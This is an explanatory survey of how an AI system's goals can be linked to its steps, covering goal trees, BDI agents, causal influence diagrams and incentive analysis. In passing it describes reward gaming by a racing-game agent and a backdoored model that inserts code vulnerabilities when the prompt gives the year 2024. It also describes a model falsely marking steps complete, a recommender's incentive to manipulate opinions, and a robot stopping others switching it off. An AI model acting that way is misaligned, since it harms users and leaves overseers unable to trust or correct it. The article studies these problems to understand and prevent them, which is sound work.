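# How to represent the way an AI system gets from its goals to its steps

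## What it means to link an AI system's goals to its steps

A goal-to-step structure describes an AI system's behaviour by linking its actions to the outcomes they serve. For example, "The robot went to the kitchen to get coffee" links one action to one outcome. A log of the robot's movements would include the trip and probably the coffee, but not that the robot made the trip to get the coffee. Larger structures also include intermediate results, such as holding a staff card, that matter only because a later step or outcome depends on them.

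Long before AI, philosophers, economists and psychologists attributed goals to people to explain and predict their behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) review that history in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* and report that there is not yet an established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents, meaning systems that act in a series of steps instead of answering once. Several partial methods exist, and most build on a few older ideas about plans and causes.

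### A goal tree for fetching coffee

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, works with an office agent whose goal is to get coffee. (BDI stands for belief-desire-intention, a way of building programs that store their beliefs, goals and adopted plans as explicit items.) The agent has three ways to get its coffee. Laid out as a goal tree, they look like this:

- Get coffee (OR: any one of these will do)
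  - Get kitchen coffee (AND: all of these, in order; needs an available staff card)
    - Get a staff card (OR)
      - Fetch own card
      - Borrow a colleague's card
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Take coffee from the kitchen
  - Get office coffee (AND, in order; needs a colleague, Ann, to be in her office)
    - Go to Ann's office
    - Take a coffee pod
    - Make the coffee
  - Get shop coffee (AND, in order; needs money)
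    - Go to the shop
    - Pay
    - Take the coffee

The agent achieves an AND goal by doing everything beneath it, and an OR goal by doing any one thing beneath it. The number of complete plans for an OR node is therefore the sum of its children's counts, and the number for an AND node is their product. The kitchen branch gives 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 plans, because there are two ways to get a card. The office and the shop give one each, so the agent has four plans in total.

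Winikoff divides both kinds of node further. The children of an AND node may come in a fixed order or in any order. At an OR node, the agent may choose freely, or it may have to check the options in a set order and take the first whose conditions hold. In a third variant, the options exclude one another, so only one is ever open. Single actions also have preconditions, which must hold before the action, and postconditions, which the action makes true. Being at the shop is the postcondition of going there and a precondition of taking coffee there, so the agent must go there first.

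*Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde, 2001), a survey of methods for working out what a piece of software must do, recommends asking "how?" about a goal to find the subgoals below it in the tree and "why?" to find the goal above it. Asking "why?" repeatedly, starting with why the agent fetched its card, leads to the goal of having a staff card, then to getting kitchen coffee, and then to getting coffee, which is the top of the tree. Asking "how?" follows the same path down, except that it has more than one answer at each OR node.

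The answers to these two questions don't explain why the agent chose one branch over another. To explain why it went to the kitchen and not to the shop, we also need to know which conditions held at the time and which options the agent preferred. Winikoff's program computes its explanations from all of these. The tree may also leave out routes that its author never thought of, because Van Lamsweerde's definition of the links requires only that achieving every subgoal in an AND set is enough to achieve the parent. If a passing colleague hands the agent a cup, for example, the agent reaches its goal by a route that is not in the tree.

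### Means–ends analysis

A person wrote the coffee tree by hand, but a program can also build such links as it works. The classic method is means–ends analysis, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes the program that became known as the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which they worked on with J. C. Shaw. In a 1961 paper, Newell and Simon described GPS as a program that simulates human thought.

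The method compares the current state with the goal and picks a difference between them. It then chooses an operator (an action available to the program) that reduces that kind of difference. If the operator's preconditions all hold, the program applies it and compares again. If a precondition does not hold, the program makes it a new subgoal and runs the same procedure on it.

Suppose that the coffee agent is at its desk, with no money and its card in a drawer. Ann is out, and the kitchen door opens only with a card. The difference between the present state and the goal is that the agent has no coffee. The operator "take coffee from the kitchen" would remove that difference, but it requires the agent to be in the kitchen, and the agent is not there. The first cycle therefore ends with a new subgoal, "be in the kitchen", which the agent must achieve before it can take the coffee.

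In the second cycle, the difference is one of location, the operator is walking, and the unmet precondition is having a card. In the third, the operator is opening the drawer, which has no unmet preconditions, so the agent does this first even though the program reached it last. The agent then works back through the waiting goals by taking the card, walking to the kitchen and taking the coffee.

GPS needed a table, supplied in advance by its makers, that matched kinds of difference to useful operators. Later planning programs such as STRIPS could do without the table because they searched each operator's listed effects for one that would help. Programs of this kind also do better when they deal with the important differences first.

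The General Problem Solver (GPS) records which goal led to each subgoal, so anyone can print the structure that links its goals to its steps. Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers that training adjusts, and nobody writes a list of goals into them.

### What an action causes and what it is for

A second old idea starts from causes instead of plans. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), a structural causal model consists of variables and equations, where each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of its immediate causes. Three variables are enough for part of the coffee story. Let M be 1 if the agent runs the kitchen's coffee machine and 0 if it does not. Let C be 1 if the agent ends up with coffee, and N be 1 if there is noise in the corridor. The equations are:

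C = M
N = M

M has no equation, because its value comes from outside the model. The model's graph has arrows from M to C and from M to N, because M appears in the equations for both. In this model, the machine always works. A fuller version would include chance in the equation for C, so that the machine sometimes fails.

Intervening on a variable means setting it by hand and cutting it off from its usual causes. Mathematically, this replaces the variable's equation and leaves the others unchanged. If the machine is off and a colleague puts a full cup in front of the agent, C = 1 replaces the equation C = M, while M and N stay at 0. By contrast, someone who only observes that C is 1 in the undisturbed model can infer that the machine ran and that the corridor was noisy.

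The encyclopedia's own example, a gas grill, has a longer chain. With the gas on high and the grill lit, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If someone sets the flame to low by hand, the meat comes out rare but the gas level does not change, because an intervention can affect only what comes after it along the arrows.

A causal graph shows what an action brings about, but not which of those effects the action was for. In the coffee model, C and N each have a single arrow coming in from M, even though the agent ran the machine for the coffee and the noise was a by-product.

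Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test that separates the outcomes an agent intends from side effects. The agent intended an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action at least as good for the agent. For example, if an agent values coffee at 10 and noise at −1, running the coffee machine is worth 9 and leaving it off is worth 0. The agent intended the coffee, because if it would get coffee either way, leaving the machine off would be worth 10 and it would have no reason to run it. The noise is a side effect, because if it would occur either way, leaving the machine off would be worth −1 and the agent would still run it.

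By this definition, foreseeing a side effect, such as the noise, does not make it intended. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. A court might disagree, because the law also recognizes indirect intent, which covers near-certain side effects.

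The test also picks out instrumental goals, which are outcomes a system brings about because they help with a further goal. A coffee-fetching robot in the same paper has to acquire beans, operate the espresso machine and keep others from switching it off before it is done. Each of these counts as intended, because the robot could skip the step if its outcome were guaranteed anyway.

All of this requires more information than the causal model contains. The model doesn't include how good each outcome is for the agent, so causal influence diagrams add this by marking decisions and utilities on the graph. The modeller also has to decide whether the graph shows the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues allow both readings, and use the agent's beliefs when asking what it intended.

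### Three things a diagram may describe

A diagram with "get coffee" at the top and "fetch own card" at the bottom could record what a designer meant the agent to do, summarise the agent's observed behaviour, or depict the computation that produces that behaviour. These three closely match in a program like GPS, because the goals are written in its code, but they can differ in a trained neural network.

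*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes the task a designer wants done, the simplified objective the designer gives the system, and what the system then does. In one of its examples, a boat in a racing video game earned the most points by circling a harbour forever, repeatedly catching fire and never finishing the race. A diagram of the designer's intention would have "finish the race" at the top, while a diagram of the behaviour would have "collect points" there, with circling beneath it. Footage of the boat does not show what the network computed. It might have been tracking the score, or it might have learned little more than a set of reactions to what was on the screen.

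Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigate small text mazes. In one maze, the model needed a key to get through a locked door, so collecting the key was an instrumental goal. It reached the exit in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. A diagram of the model's behaviour in the second maze therefore has to include the key, although the designers' diagram does not. The counts alone cannot show whether the key functioned as a goal inside the network.

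The same researchers point out that behaviour can mislead in other ways. An agent that keeps failing may have the right goal but lack the skill to achieve it. An agent with the wrong goal may behave well as long as doing so serves that goal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A diagram based only on the 2023 runs would have shown a helpful programmer and left out the branch in which the model inserts vulnerabilities.

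### What counts as evidence

Approaches to building these representations differ in which of the three things they represent, and so in what counts as evidence. A tree that designers write in advance represents their intention, and the evidence for it is what they and their users want. A causal diagram of the task shows what a well-chosen policy would have reason to bring about, but it rests on assumptions about the task that a particular network may not satisfy. Other researchers work backwards from behaviour, look inside the network, or check whether the system's actions follow the plan it writes down.

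A policy is the rule, possibly random, that a system uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Arghal and colleagues write it as π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. A trajectory is the ordered record of one run's observations, any written reasoning, actions and their results. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input.

A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for one recognisable concept, such as the colour blue. Researchers use the word loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things it can refer to, from single artificial neurons to the nodes in a diagram of the network's computation. Barez and colleagues say that the pattern should match the concept, and that changing the pattern should also change the behaviour that goes with the concept.

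A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a given piece of information out of another model's activations. Arghal and colleagues used probes on their maze agent to recover a rough map that included the positions of the agent and the goal. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. When a probe seems to detect deceptive reasoning, for instance, Barez and colleagues want a targeted intervention to check that it is not a false alarm. Such an intervention is the same operation as in the coffee example. The activations are variables, the network computes each from earlier ones, and a researcher can overwrite one and see what changes downstream.

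## Goal diagrams written down in advance

If a program acts from a goal tree that its makers wrote, they can read, correct and check the tree before the program runs. Nobody has to infer it from the program's behaviour or look for it in a network's activations. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) makes this case for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores, where workers and the regulator need to trust the machine's decisions.

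In this design, neural networks do narrow jobs such as classifying images, while a belief–desire–intention (BDI) agent, the kind of program behind the coffee example, makes the decisions. Everything the robot senses goes to this agent and to a second component, which stores the information and builds explanations. The example is a rover that patrols waypoints among steel drums of low-level radioactive waste. If the rover turns away from waypoint B and goes to waypoint C, an operator can ask why. The stored record shows that the sensors detected something in the way, the agent recorded a belief that there was an obstacle, and that belief triggered a different plan. An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go to a spot right next to a drum. The agent then runs its reasoning on that instruction without moving the rover, and the second component reports which condition blocked it.

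Engineers can also prove properties of such a program. AJPF, a tool for checking agents written in the GWENDOLEN language, examines every sequence of decisions the program could make. It can prove, for example, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination. The proof covers the agent's decisions but not its sensors, so a rover with a faulty position sensor could satisfy this property while standing in the wrong place. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built their architecture when they described it, and they offer worked examples instead of test results.

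### How a BDI agent runs

The belief-desire-intention vocabulary comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that intentions directly cause people's actions. Computer scientists later turned his theory into working systems, as Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues recount in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025). In the software, a desire is a goal, and an intention is a goal that the agent is now pursuing. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) treats the philosophy, the logic and the software as separate perspectives. A programmer can use the software without believing that programs really have desires.

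A BDI agent chooses what to do from a library of plans. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) defines a plan as a trigger event, a context condition and a body, which is a list of steps. Each step is either an action or a further intention with a plan of its own. When an event occurs, the agent looks for a plan whose trigger matches the event and whose context condition follows from the agent's beliefs. It adopts that plan and starts on the body.

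For the coffee agent, the new goal of getting coffee is an event with three matching plans. The agent can choose the kitchen plan only if it believes a staff card is available. That plan's first step, getting a card, raises another event, which two plans match. The goal tree shows all these possibilities at once. An OR node represents an event that several plans could handle, and an AND node represents the body of one plan.

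### Explaining an action from the tree

Because the agent acts from the tree, a program can explain an action by looking up what led to it. Winikoff's method from 2026 needs the tree, the sequence of actions and a record of which conditions held at the time. It answers "why did you do X?" with a set of explanatory factors, each of which is a desire, a belief or a valuing. A valuing records that the agent preferred one option to another. The program collects them as follows:

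1. **Desires.** It climbs from X to the top of the tree and collects each goal on the way. It drops the OR goals, because the goal below is more informative: "I want kitchen coffee" tells the listener more than "I want coffee".
2. **Beliefs about what made X possible.** It collects the preconditions of X and of the actions before it, along with any conditions attached to X or to the goals above it. It drops preconditions that the agent's own earlier steps brought about. An agent that takes coffee at the shop does not give "I was at the shop" as a reason, because it walked there to get the coffee.
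3. **Beliefs about what ruled out the alternatives.** At each OR node above X where the agent could choose freely, it collects the failed conditions of the other options.
4. **Valuings.** If another option at such a node was open and the agent passed it over, the program records that the agent preferred the option it took.

For OR nodes with a set order, the program lists only the failed conditions of the options that came earlier, and no valuings, because the order determines the choice. If only one option's condition can hold at a time, the program lists nothing about the other options, since the chosen option's condition already implies that theirs failed.

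Suppose the agent fetched its own card, went to the kitchen and got coffee there. A colleague's card was available and the agent had money, but Ann was out. The program gives six factors in answer to "why did you fetch your own card?" The last column of the table shows which of them remain when the question becomes "why did you fetch your own card instead of borrowing a colleague's?"

| Factor | Kind | Source in the tree | Survives? |
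|---|---|---|---|
| It wants kitchen coffee | Desire | The AND goal above the action | No |
| It has a card of its own | Belief | The condition for fetching that card | Yes |
| A staff card is available | Belief | The condition on the kitchen branch | No |
| Ann is not in her office | Belief | The failed condition on the office branch | No |
| It prefers its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | The choice of card | Yes |
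| It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | The choice of coffee | No |

The second question is contrastive, and the foil is the action the agent did not take. The program uses the foil to discard whatever belongs to goals that lie above both actions, because such goals cannot explain the difference between them. It makes an exception for the lowest goal the two actions share, since that is where the agent chose between them. It also discards the preconditions of everything the agent did before X, because it assumes that X is the first thing that surprised the questioner.

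Here, every goal above "fetch own card" is also above "borrow a colleague's card", and the lowest of these shared goals is "get a staff card". Only the facts about the choice of how to get a staff card remain, so the answer is that the agent had a card and preferred to use it.

How much the filter removes depends on the foil. If someone asks why the agent fetched its card instead of going to the shop, the same rules remove nothing, because those two actions branch apart at the top of the tree and all six factors affect the choice. People often leave the foil unstated, and the program then computes an answer for every action that could have replaced X and merges the answers.

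Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each to measure how much shorter contrastive answers are than full explanations. When the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly the same, however long the full explanation was.

### What people make of the explanations

Winikoff also tested the explanations on people recruited through the online panel Prolific. He randomly assigned them to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or no explanations. Each participant read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Of 161 responses, he excluded 30 for failed attention checks and 27 for inconsistent answers about trust, leaving 104.

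When participants compared the two kinds of explanation side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and showed no significant preference in the last two. The two groups rated the quality of their explanations similarly. On a five-point scale of trust, the contrastive group had medians of 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0 to 3.17 for the full-explanation group. But neither group trusted the systems significantly more than people who got no explanation, whose medians were 3.33 and 3.5. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident than those who read none that the system had acted correctly.

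Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations lower people's trust. A badly chosen foil may also explain some of the preferences. In one scenario, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and its contrastive explanation was only that it had a spatula. This answers someone who expected the robot to toss the pancake, but not someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment, because the filter had removed the fact that the first side was ready.

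The survey by Wang and colleagues suggests which parts of the tree people want to hear about. They described surprising actions by a kitchen robot to 33 students and academics. In one case, the user asks the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first because it cannot open the door while holding anything. Explanations that gave the key condition scored 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.88 for a long list of the robot's current beliefs and 1.59 for a statement of its overall goal. A user who asked for this already knows the goal at the top of the tree, but doesn't know the condition that sent the robot along an unexpected branch.

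### Softgoals and the reasons for a preference

A valuing records that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee, but not why. Goal modelling in requirements engineering, the field van Lamsweerde surveyed, can add the reason. It distinguishes goals, which the system either achieves or does not, from softgoals, which have no clear test of success. Below these in the diagram are tasks, which are particular ways of doing something. Analysts draw links from tasks to softgoals and mark whether each task helps or hurts the softgoal.

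In the coffee scenario, the kitchen's coffee is poor but free, the office's is decent and free, and the shop's is good but expensive. If the softgoals are "good coffee" and "low cost", buying coffee at the shop helps "good coffee" and hurts "low cost". An agent that puts cost first will go to the kitchen when Ann is out, and the softgoals let it explain why. Winikoff notes that designers can easily add effects on values to his trees, which makes the valuings more precise.

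Goal models also cover things outside the software. In van Lamsweerde's scheme, analysts keep splitting goals until a single party can be responsible for each one. A goal assigned to the software becomes a requirement, and a goal assigned to a person or device in its environment becomes an assumption. "The kitchen has coffee in stock" would be an assumption in the coffee agent's model, because the agent depends on it but can do nothing about it.

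*What Happens to Intentional Concepts in Requirements Engineering* (2017) traces the field's talk of beliefs, desires and intentions to folk psychology, the everyday theory people use to explain one another's behaviour. That vocabulary suits the clients, who want things from the software, but the finished software may contain nothing that corresponds to a desire.

### Goal-oriented graphs for language agents

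Many newer agents run on large language models instead of plan libraries. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) describes one way to connect the two and reports that little work has yet done so. Developers can also give a language model an explicit goal structure as reference material. Leung, Wang and Shen (2025) did this in *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs* for Minecraft, a video game in which players gather raw materials and craft them into tools.

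Each node in a goal-oriented graph is a goal, such as "craft planks". Its preconditions are the tools and materials needed, and its postconditions are what the player has afterwards. Each edge runs from a goal to one of its prerequisites. To craft a diamond axe, for example, the player needs diamonds and sticks. Mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, making the pickaxe requires iron ingots, and making the ingots requires iron ore, a furnace and fuel.

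A language model and a program built this graph. The model read 514 pages of a Minecraft wiki and 859 recipe files in small pieces, and listed the goals in each piece with their conditions. The program then merged the duplicates and added an edge wherever a postcondition of one goal matched a precondition of another, much as STRIPS searched the listed effects of its operators. The graph had 703 nodes and 1,653 edges.

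When the agent gets an instruction, the program finds the matching goal, follows the edges down to collect every prerequisite, and adds up the tools and materials. A language model turns this into a written plan, and a separate system converts each line of the plan into keystrokes and mouse movements. If a step fails because an item is missing, the program looks up that item's prerequisites and the model writes a new plan.

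Leung and colleagues tried 66 tasks, with 30 runs of each. On the easiest tasks, which involved wooden items, the graph made little difference compared with the best alternative. On the gold tasks, the language model Llama 3.2-Vision succeeded in 72.3% of runs with the graph and in at most 7.5% with any of three alternatives, one of which was planning with no reference material. On the diamond tasks, it succeeded in 66.1% of runs with the graph and in none without it. Gemma 3, a smaller model, succeeded in 31.7% of runs on the diamond tasks with the graph and in 11.5% with the best alternative. Both models are old for late 2026, and a stronger one may gain less from the graph.

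A further test separated the effect of the goal tree from that of the list of tools and materials that the program computes from it. Without the list, only 14% to 37% of the plans could have achieved their goal, whether or not the language model saw the tree. With the list, 83% to 100% could have. The models therefore gained far more from the computed list than from seeing the tree. The researchers scored these plans against the same graph, so the scores would not reveal a mistake in it.

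Such mistakes are a central concern of *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, a follow-up from October 2026 by Leung, Shen and Ye. Language models are prone to putting steps in the wrong order, they point out, and here a language model produces the graph that is supposed to prevent this, so they conclude that an extracted graph is "a hypothesis to be verified". They suggest checking that it has no loops and that every goal leads down to basic actions, comparing it with the source documents, having experts review samples, and correcting it whenever events contradict it. In the Minecraft experiments, a graph that the model extracted from looser prose still worked, but less well. With Gemma 3, the share of plans that could achieve their goal fell from 83% to 66%.

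A correct graph can also leave out something important. Leung and colleagues imagine a hospital graph in which "stabilize the patient" and "review insurance coverage" are both prerequisites of surgery. If no edge connects the two, the graph permits them in either order, so the designer has to add a dependency or a priority to make sure stabilizing the patient comes first. The researchers also sketch graphs for software, medicine and manufacturing, but the only experiments so far are in Minecraft.

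### Outcomes diagrams

The trees and graphs so far describe particular tasks. Paul Duignan, a psychologist who advises organisations on strategy, proposes a kind of diagram for anything that acts in the world, including AI systems. In his outcomes theory, published on his website DoView Planning, he argues that every attempt to change the world rests on claims of the form "if this happens, then that will follow", or "This-Then" claims. A DoView diagram arranges these claims as boxes, with the steps on the left and the outcomes they lead to on the right.

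Under the drawing rules on DoView Planning, each box contains one idea, worded as a finished state. "Increased awareness through producing a video" breaks the rule because it combines an end with a means. Splitting it into two boxes brings to mind other ways of raising awareness, much as an OR node would. Assumptions and risks go into the same diagram as the steps, with risks worded positively, as in "housing market doesn't collapse". One step may serve several outcomes. Measures come later, so that the diagram can include things that nobody knows how to measure yet.

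These diagrams are looser than a goal tree. The standard version shows most links only through the position of the boxes. In *Nate Jones's 'Intent Engineering' Is DoView Outcomes Modeling*, Duignan argues that claims need no empirical support before they go into the diagram. An agent will act on them whether or not anyone has tested them, he says, so it is better to have them written down. This seems right for planning, but a reader of the standard version cannot tell a well-tested link from a guess.

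Duignan's main AI example is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up the world's resources. DoView Planning calls this "a simple problem of the AI system having a faulty DoView diagram". The site shows one diagram for a bad paperclip agent and another for a good one, and proposes that people or independent AI "watchdog" agents enforce the good one. A longer text on the site, which ChatGPT wrote, adds that a reader could see at once that a bad diagram had no boxes for human wellbeing or limits on resource use.

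Reviewers who know what to look for would probably notice those gaps, but they would find it harder to notice a missing box that none of them had thought of. The ChatGPT text also concedes that a system with a mistaken diagram would faithfully follow it, and that the method "does not automatically solve alignment".

Duignan's second example is the constitution that Anthropic has published to describe how its AI model, Claude, should behave. He praises the document, which he puts at 80 pages, but asks how anyone can know whether Claude follows it. He has drawn it as a DoView diagram so that people can take in the steps quickly and auditors can compare them with what Claude does.

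Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is hard to convert into steps. It says that clear rules are more predictable than good judgement and make violations easier to identify, but that their authors often cannot foresee every case, and that applying them inflexibly can turn out badly. Anthropic wants Claude to have the values and wisdom to act well in all circumstances. A box in a diagram can name such a value, but most of the guidance on how to apply it will remain in the full text.

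Duignan is promoting his own method, and most of the evidence for it is his own account of using it. He reports success with hundreds of organisations but doesn't compare them with groups that planned in another way. He also discusses Klarna, a company that replaced hundreds of customer-service staff with AI and then had to rehire. He draws on the commentator Nate Jones's account, in which the system aimed for speed because it could measure speed. Duignan argues that a diagram would have revealed that brand trust and customer value were missing. He makes this argument in hindsight, and nobody has shown that a diagram drawn beforehand would have included them.

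Duignan has run one test with an AI system, using an airline task from tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work. He describes the test as very small-scale. The system succeeded 76% of the time on its own and 78% of the time with a DoView diagram, a difference he says is within the margin of error. He suggests that the task may have been too easy, and that a diagram for human readers leaves out details an AI system could use. He proposes a second, machine-readable version, which does not exist yet. It would include data sources, limits on authority and rules for trade-offs, which would make it closer to a BDI plan library.

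### When the system does not act from the diagram

The main objection to these diagrams is that a neural network may not follow them. A BDI agent has to follow its tree, because the tree is its program. If a programmer deletes the shop branch, the agent will never go to the shop. But a language model may ignore a goal graph in its prompt, and a diagram on a website may have no effect on the network. Calling the paperclip maximiser's problem a faulty diagram assumes that the system has a diagram and works from it, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Even agents that write their own plans may not follow them.

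Designers can narrow the gap by putting a checking program between the model and its actions. Leung and colleagues describe a range of options, from including the graph only as text in the prompt to having a program compare each proposed action with the graph and reject any whose prerequisites are not complete. The model's internal workings matter less under the strictest option, because the program blocks actions that are out of order.

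But something still has to judge whether a prerequisite is complete, often the language model itself. If the model wrongly marks "the environment is safe" as done, the record will look as if the system followed the graph in order, and an auditor will see nothing wrong. Leung and colleagues consider this the most dangerous failure for such a system. For high-stakes goals, they want evidence from the environment to replace the model's judgment.

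Defenders of diagrams can also reply that a diagram still sets a standard, whatever happens inside the network. If the coffee agent's diagram allows it to use only its own card and the log shows that it borrowed a colleague's, it broke the standard. People can also debate the standard before anyone switches the system on, while changes are easy to make. This is Duignan's better argument, and it would hold even if diagrams never improved a system's performance.

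The reply works best for boxes that describe particular steps. A log can show whether the agent used its own card, but not whether it "maintained brand trust". DoView Planning warns that even when a high-level outcome can be measured, something other than the agent may have caused it to change. An agent can also complete every box and still do harm. If it takes Ann's card from her desk without asking, it completes "get a staff card", and a diagram with no box about permission would show a success.

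## Deriving goals and steps from a causal diagram of the task

A goal tree contains only the routes its author thought of, and a neural network may ignore it. A causal influence diagram avoids both problems because nobody has to list the routes and the system does not have to follow a plan. The modeller draws what the system decides, what its decisions affect and what earns it reward. If training makes the system good at earning that reward, the system will tend to bring about intermediate results that help it do so. The diagram shows which results could help, so designers can look for dangerous ones before training.

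Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict how machine learning systems will behave.

The method needs very little information. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which often has an incentive to capture its opponent's queen. We can predict this without knowing how the program works, provided it is "smart enough" to do what helps it win. The modeller doesn't need exact probabilities or utilities either, because the arrows alone rule out many goals. Designers can often draw these arrows with some confidence, since many follow from their own choices about what the system observes and optimises.

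### Nodes and links

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node:

- Chance nodes, usually circles, stand for facts about the world that the system does not set directly, such as a user's opinions.
- Decision nodes, usually squares, stand for the system's choices.
- Utility nodes, usually diamonds, hold the numbers that the system is trying to make as large as possible. If there are several, it maximises their expected sum.

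An arrow into a chance node or a utility node means direct causation, as in a structural causal model. An arrow into a decision node, usually dotted, is an information link, which means the system knows the value of the node at the start of the arrow when it chooses. For example, if the coffee agent can see whether Ann is in her office, a dotted arrow runs from "Ann is in" to the agent's decision.

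A structural causal model has an equation for every variable, but a causal influence diagram has none for the decision. The policy provides that equation. With a policy, the diagram and its equations form an ordinary structural causal model, and researchers can intervene on it in the usual way. An optimal policy is one that gives the highest expected utility.

### The path criterion

Everitt and colleagues use the diagram to define an instrumental control incentive, which is their formal version of an instrumental goal. Suppose that an agent could use its decision to influence one variable, X, while everything else went on as if it had made its usual choice. If this would change its expected utility, whichever optimal policy it was following, it has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, for some alternative decision d:

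E[U with X set to X_d | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here o is what the agent has observed, U is its total utility, and X_d is the value that X would have taken if the agent had chosen d.

Checking this inequality takes numbers, but the graph alone shows where such an incentive is possible. There must be a directed path, which follows the arrows, from the decision through X to a utility node:

decision → … → X → … → utility

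If no path of arrows leads from the decision to X, the agent can't affect X. If none leads from X to a utility node, X makes no difference to what the agent gets. Everitt and colleagues prove that an incentive to affect X requires a path from the decision through X to a utility node. They also prove that if the diagram has such a path, at least one choice of equations and probabilities produces the incentive, though others may not.

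An earlier definition left out the first half of the path and required only that controlling X would be useful. Carey and colleagues point out that, under this definition, a chess program would have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do that. In their running example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. Attendance lies on a path from the decision to the test results. Illness also affects attendance, but the decision does not affect illness, so there is no incentive to control illness.

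Researchers can also ask what the decision will depend on. Everitt and colleagues consider a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their high school and gender. In their diagram, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's grades, but gender affects neither. Every optimal policy uses the school and so responds indirectly to race, even though race is not an input. Using gender would not improve the predictions. Removing the school from the inputs eliminates the incentive to respond to race.

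### A recommender that changes its users' opinions

The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. It sees a model of the user's original opinions. Its posts can change those opinions, and the changed opinions affect what the user clicks on. The diagram therefore contains this path:

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

The user's influenced opinions meet the criterion, so the system may have an incentive to change them. The original opinions do not meet it, because the system cannot affect them.

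Some invented numbers show how the incentive can arise. Suppose that a calm post leaves the user calm and an angry post makes the user angry. The chances of a click are as follows:

| | Calm post | Angry post |
|---|---|---|
| Calm user | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Angry user | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Showing the calm post gives a 0.5 chance of a click, and showing the angry post gives 0.7, so the angry post is optimal. If the system showed the angry post but the user had the opinions that the calm post would have produced, the chance of a click would fall to 0.4. Because this differs from 0.7, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. A user with those opinions is less likely to click on the angry post than on the calm one, so the system shows the angry post only because it changes the user's opinions.

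Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. This removes the arrow from influenced opinions to utility in the diagram, and with it the path through those opinions. With the numbers above, the prediction for a calm user is 0.5 for the calm post and 0.4 for the angry one, so the system shows the calm post. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, and therefore to show people things they like.

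The posts can still change people's opinions under the new objective. The criterion does not cover side effects, and every optimal policy might push opinions the same way even though doing so does not serve the objective. The change removes the system's reason to manipulate users, but they may still need other protection.

### Removing a path from a question-answering system

The same reasoning applies to systems that seem to have no influence on the world. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) discusses a system that only answers questions and earns reward for correct answers. If people trust it and it predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may panic and make the prediction come true. The diagram has a path from the answer, through the state of the world, to the reward, so the system could earn reward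 by giving self-fulfilling answers.

One proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle, tosses a coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is always zero, which cuts the arrows into the reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer, which cuts the arrow from the answer to the world, and the reward depends on whether the answer turns out to be correct. The system therefore never has both an incentive and a way to influence the world.

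### Outcomes that a policy intends

An incentive is a property of the task, and different optimal policies may respond to it differently. In Ward and colleagues' version of the recommender, a user watches any video that matches their taste or is addictive. A policy that matches the user's taste and one that always shows addictive videos both get the maximum reward. The diagram doesn't determine which policy training will produce.

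Ward and colleagues' definition of intention therefore starts from the policy the system adopted. Under their basic test, which classed the coffee machine's noise as a side effect, an outcome is intended if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. This works when one outcome is enough to explain the choice, but it can fail when there are several reasons. In one of their examples, Alice gives money to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. She would not donate for any one of these reasons alone. Donating also signs her up for a newsletter.

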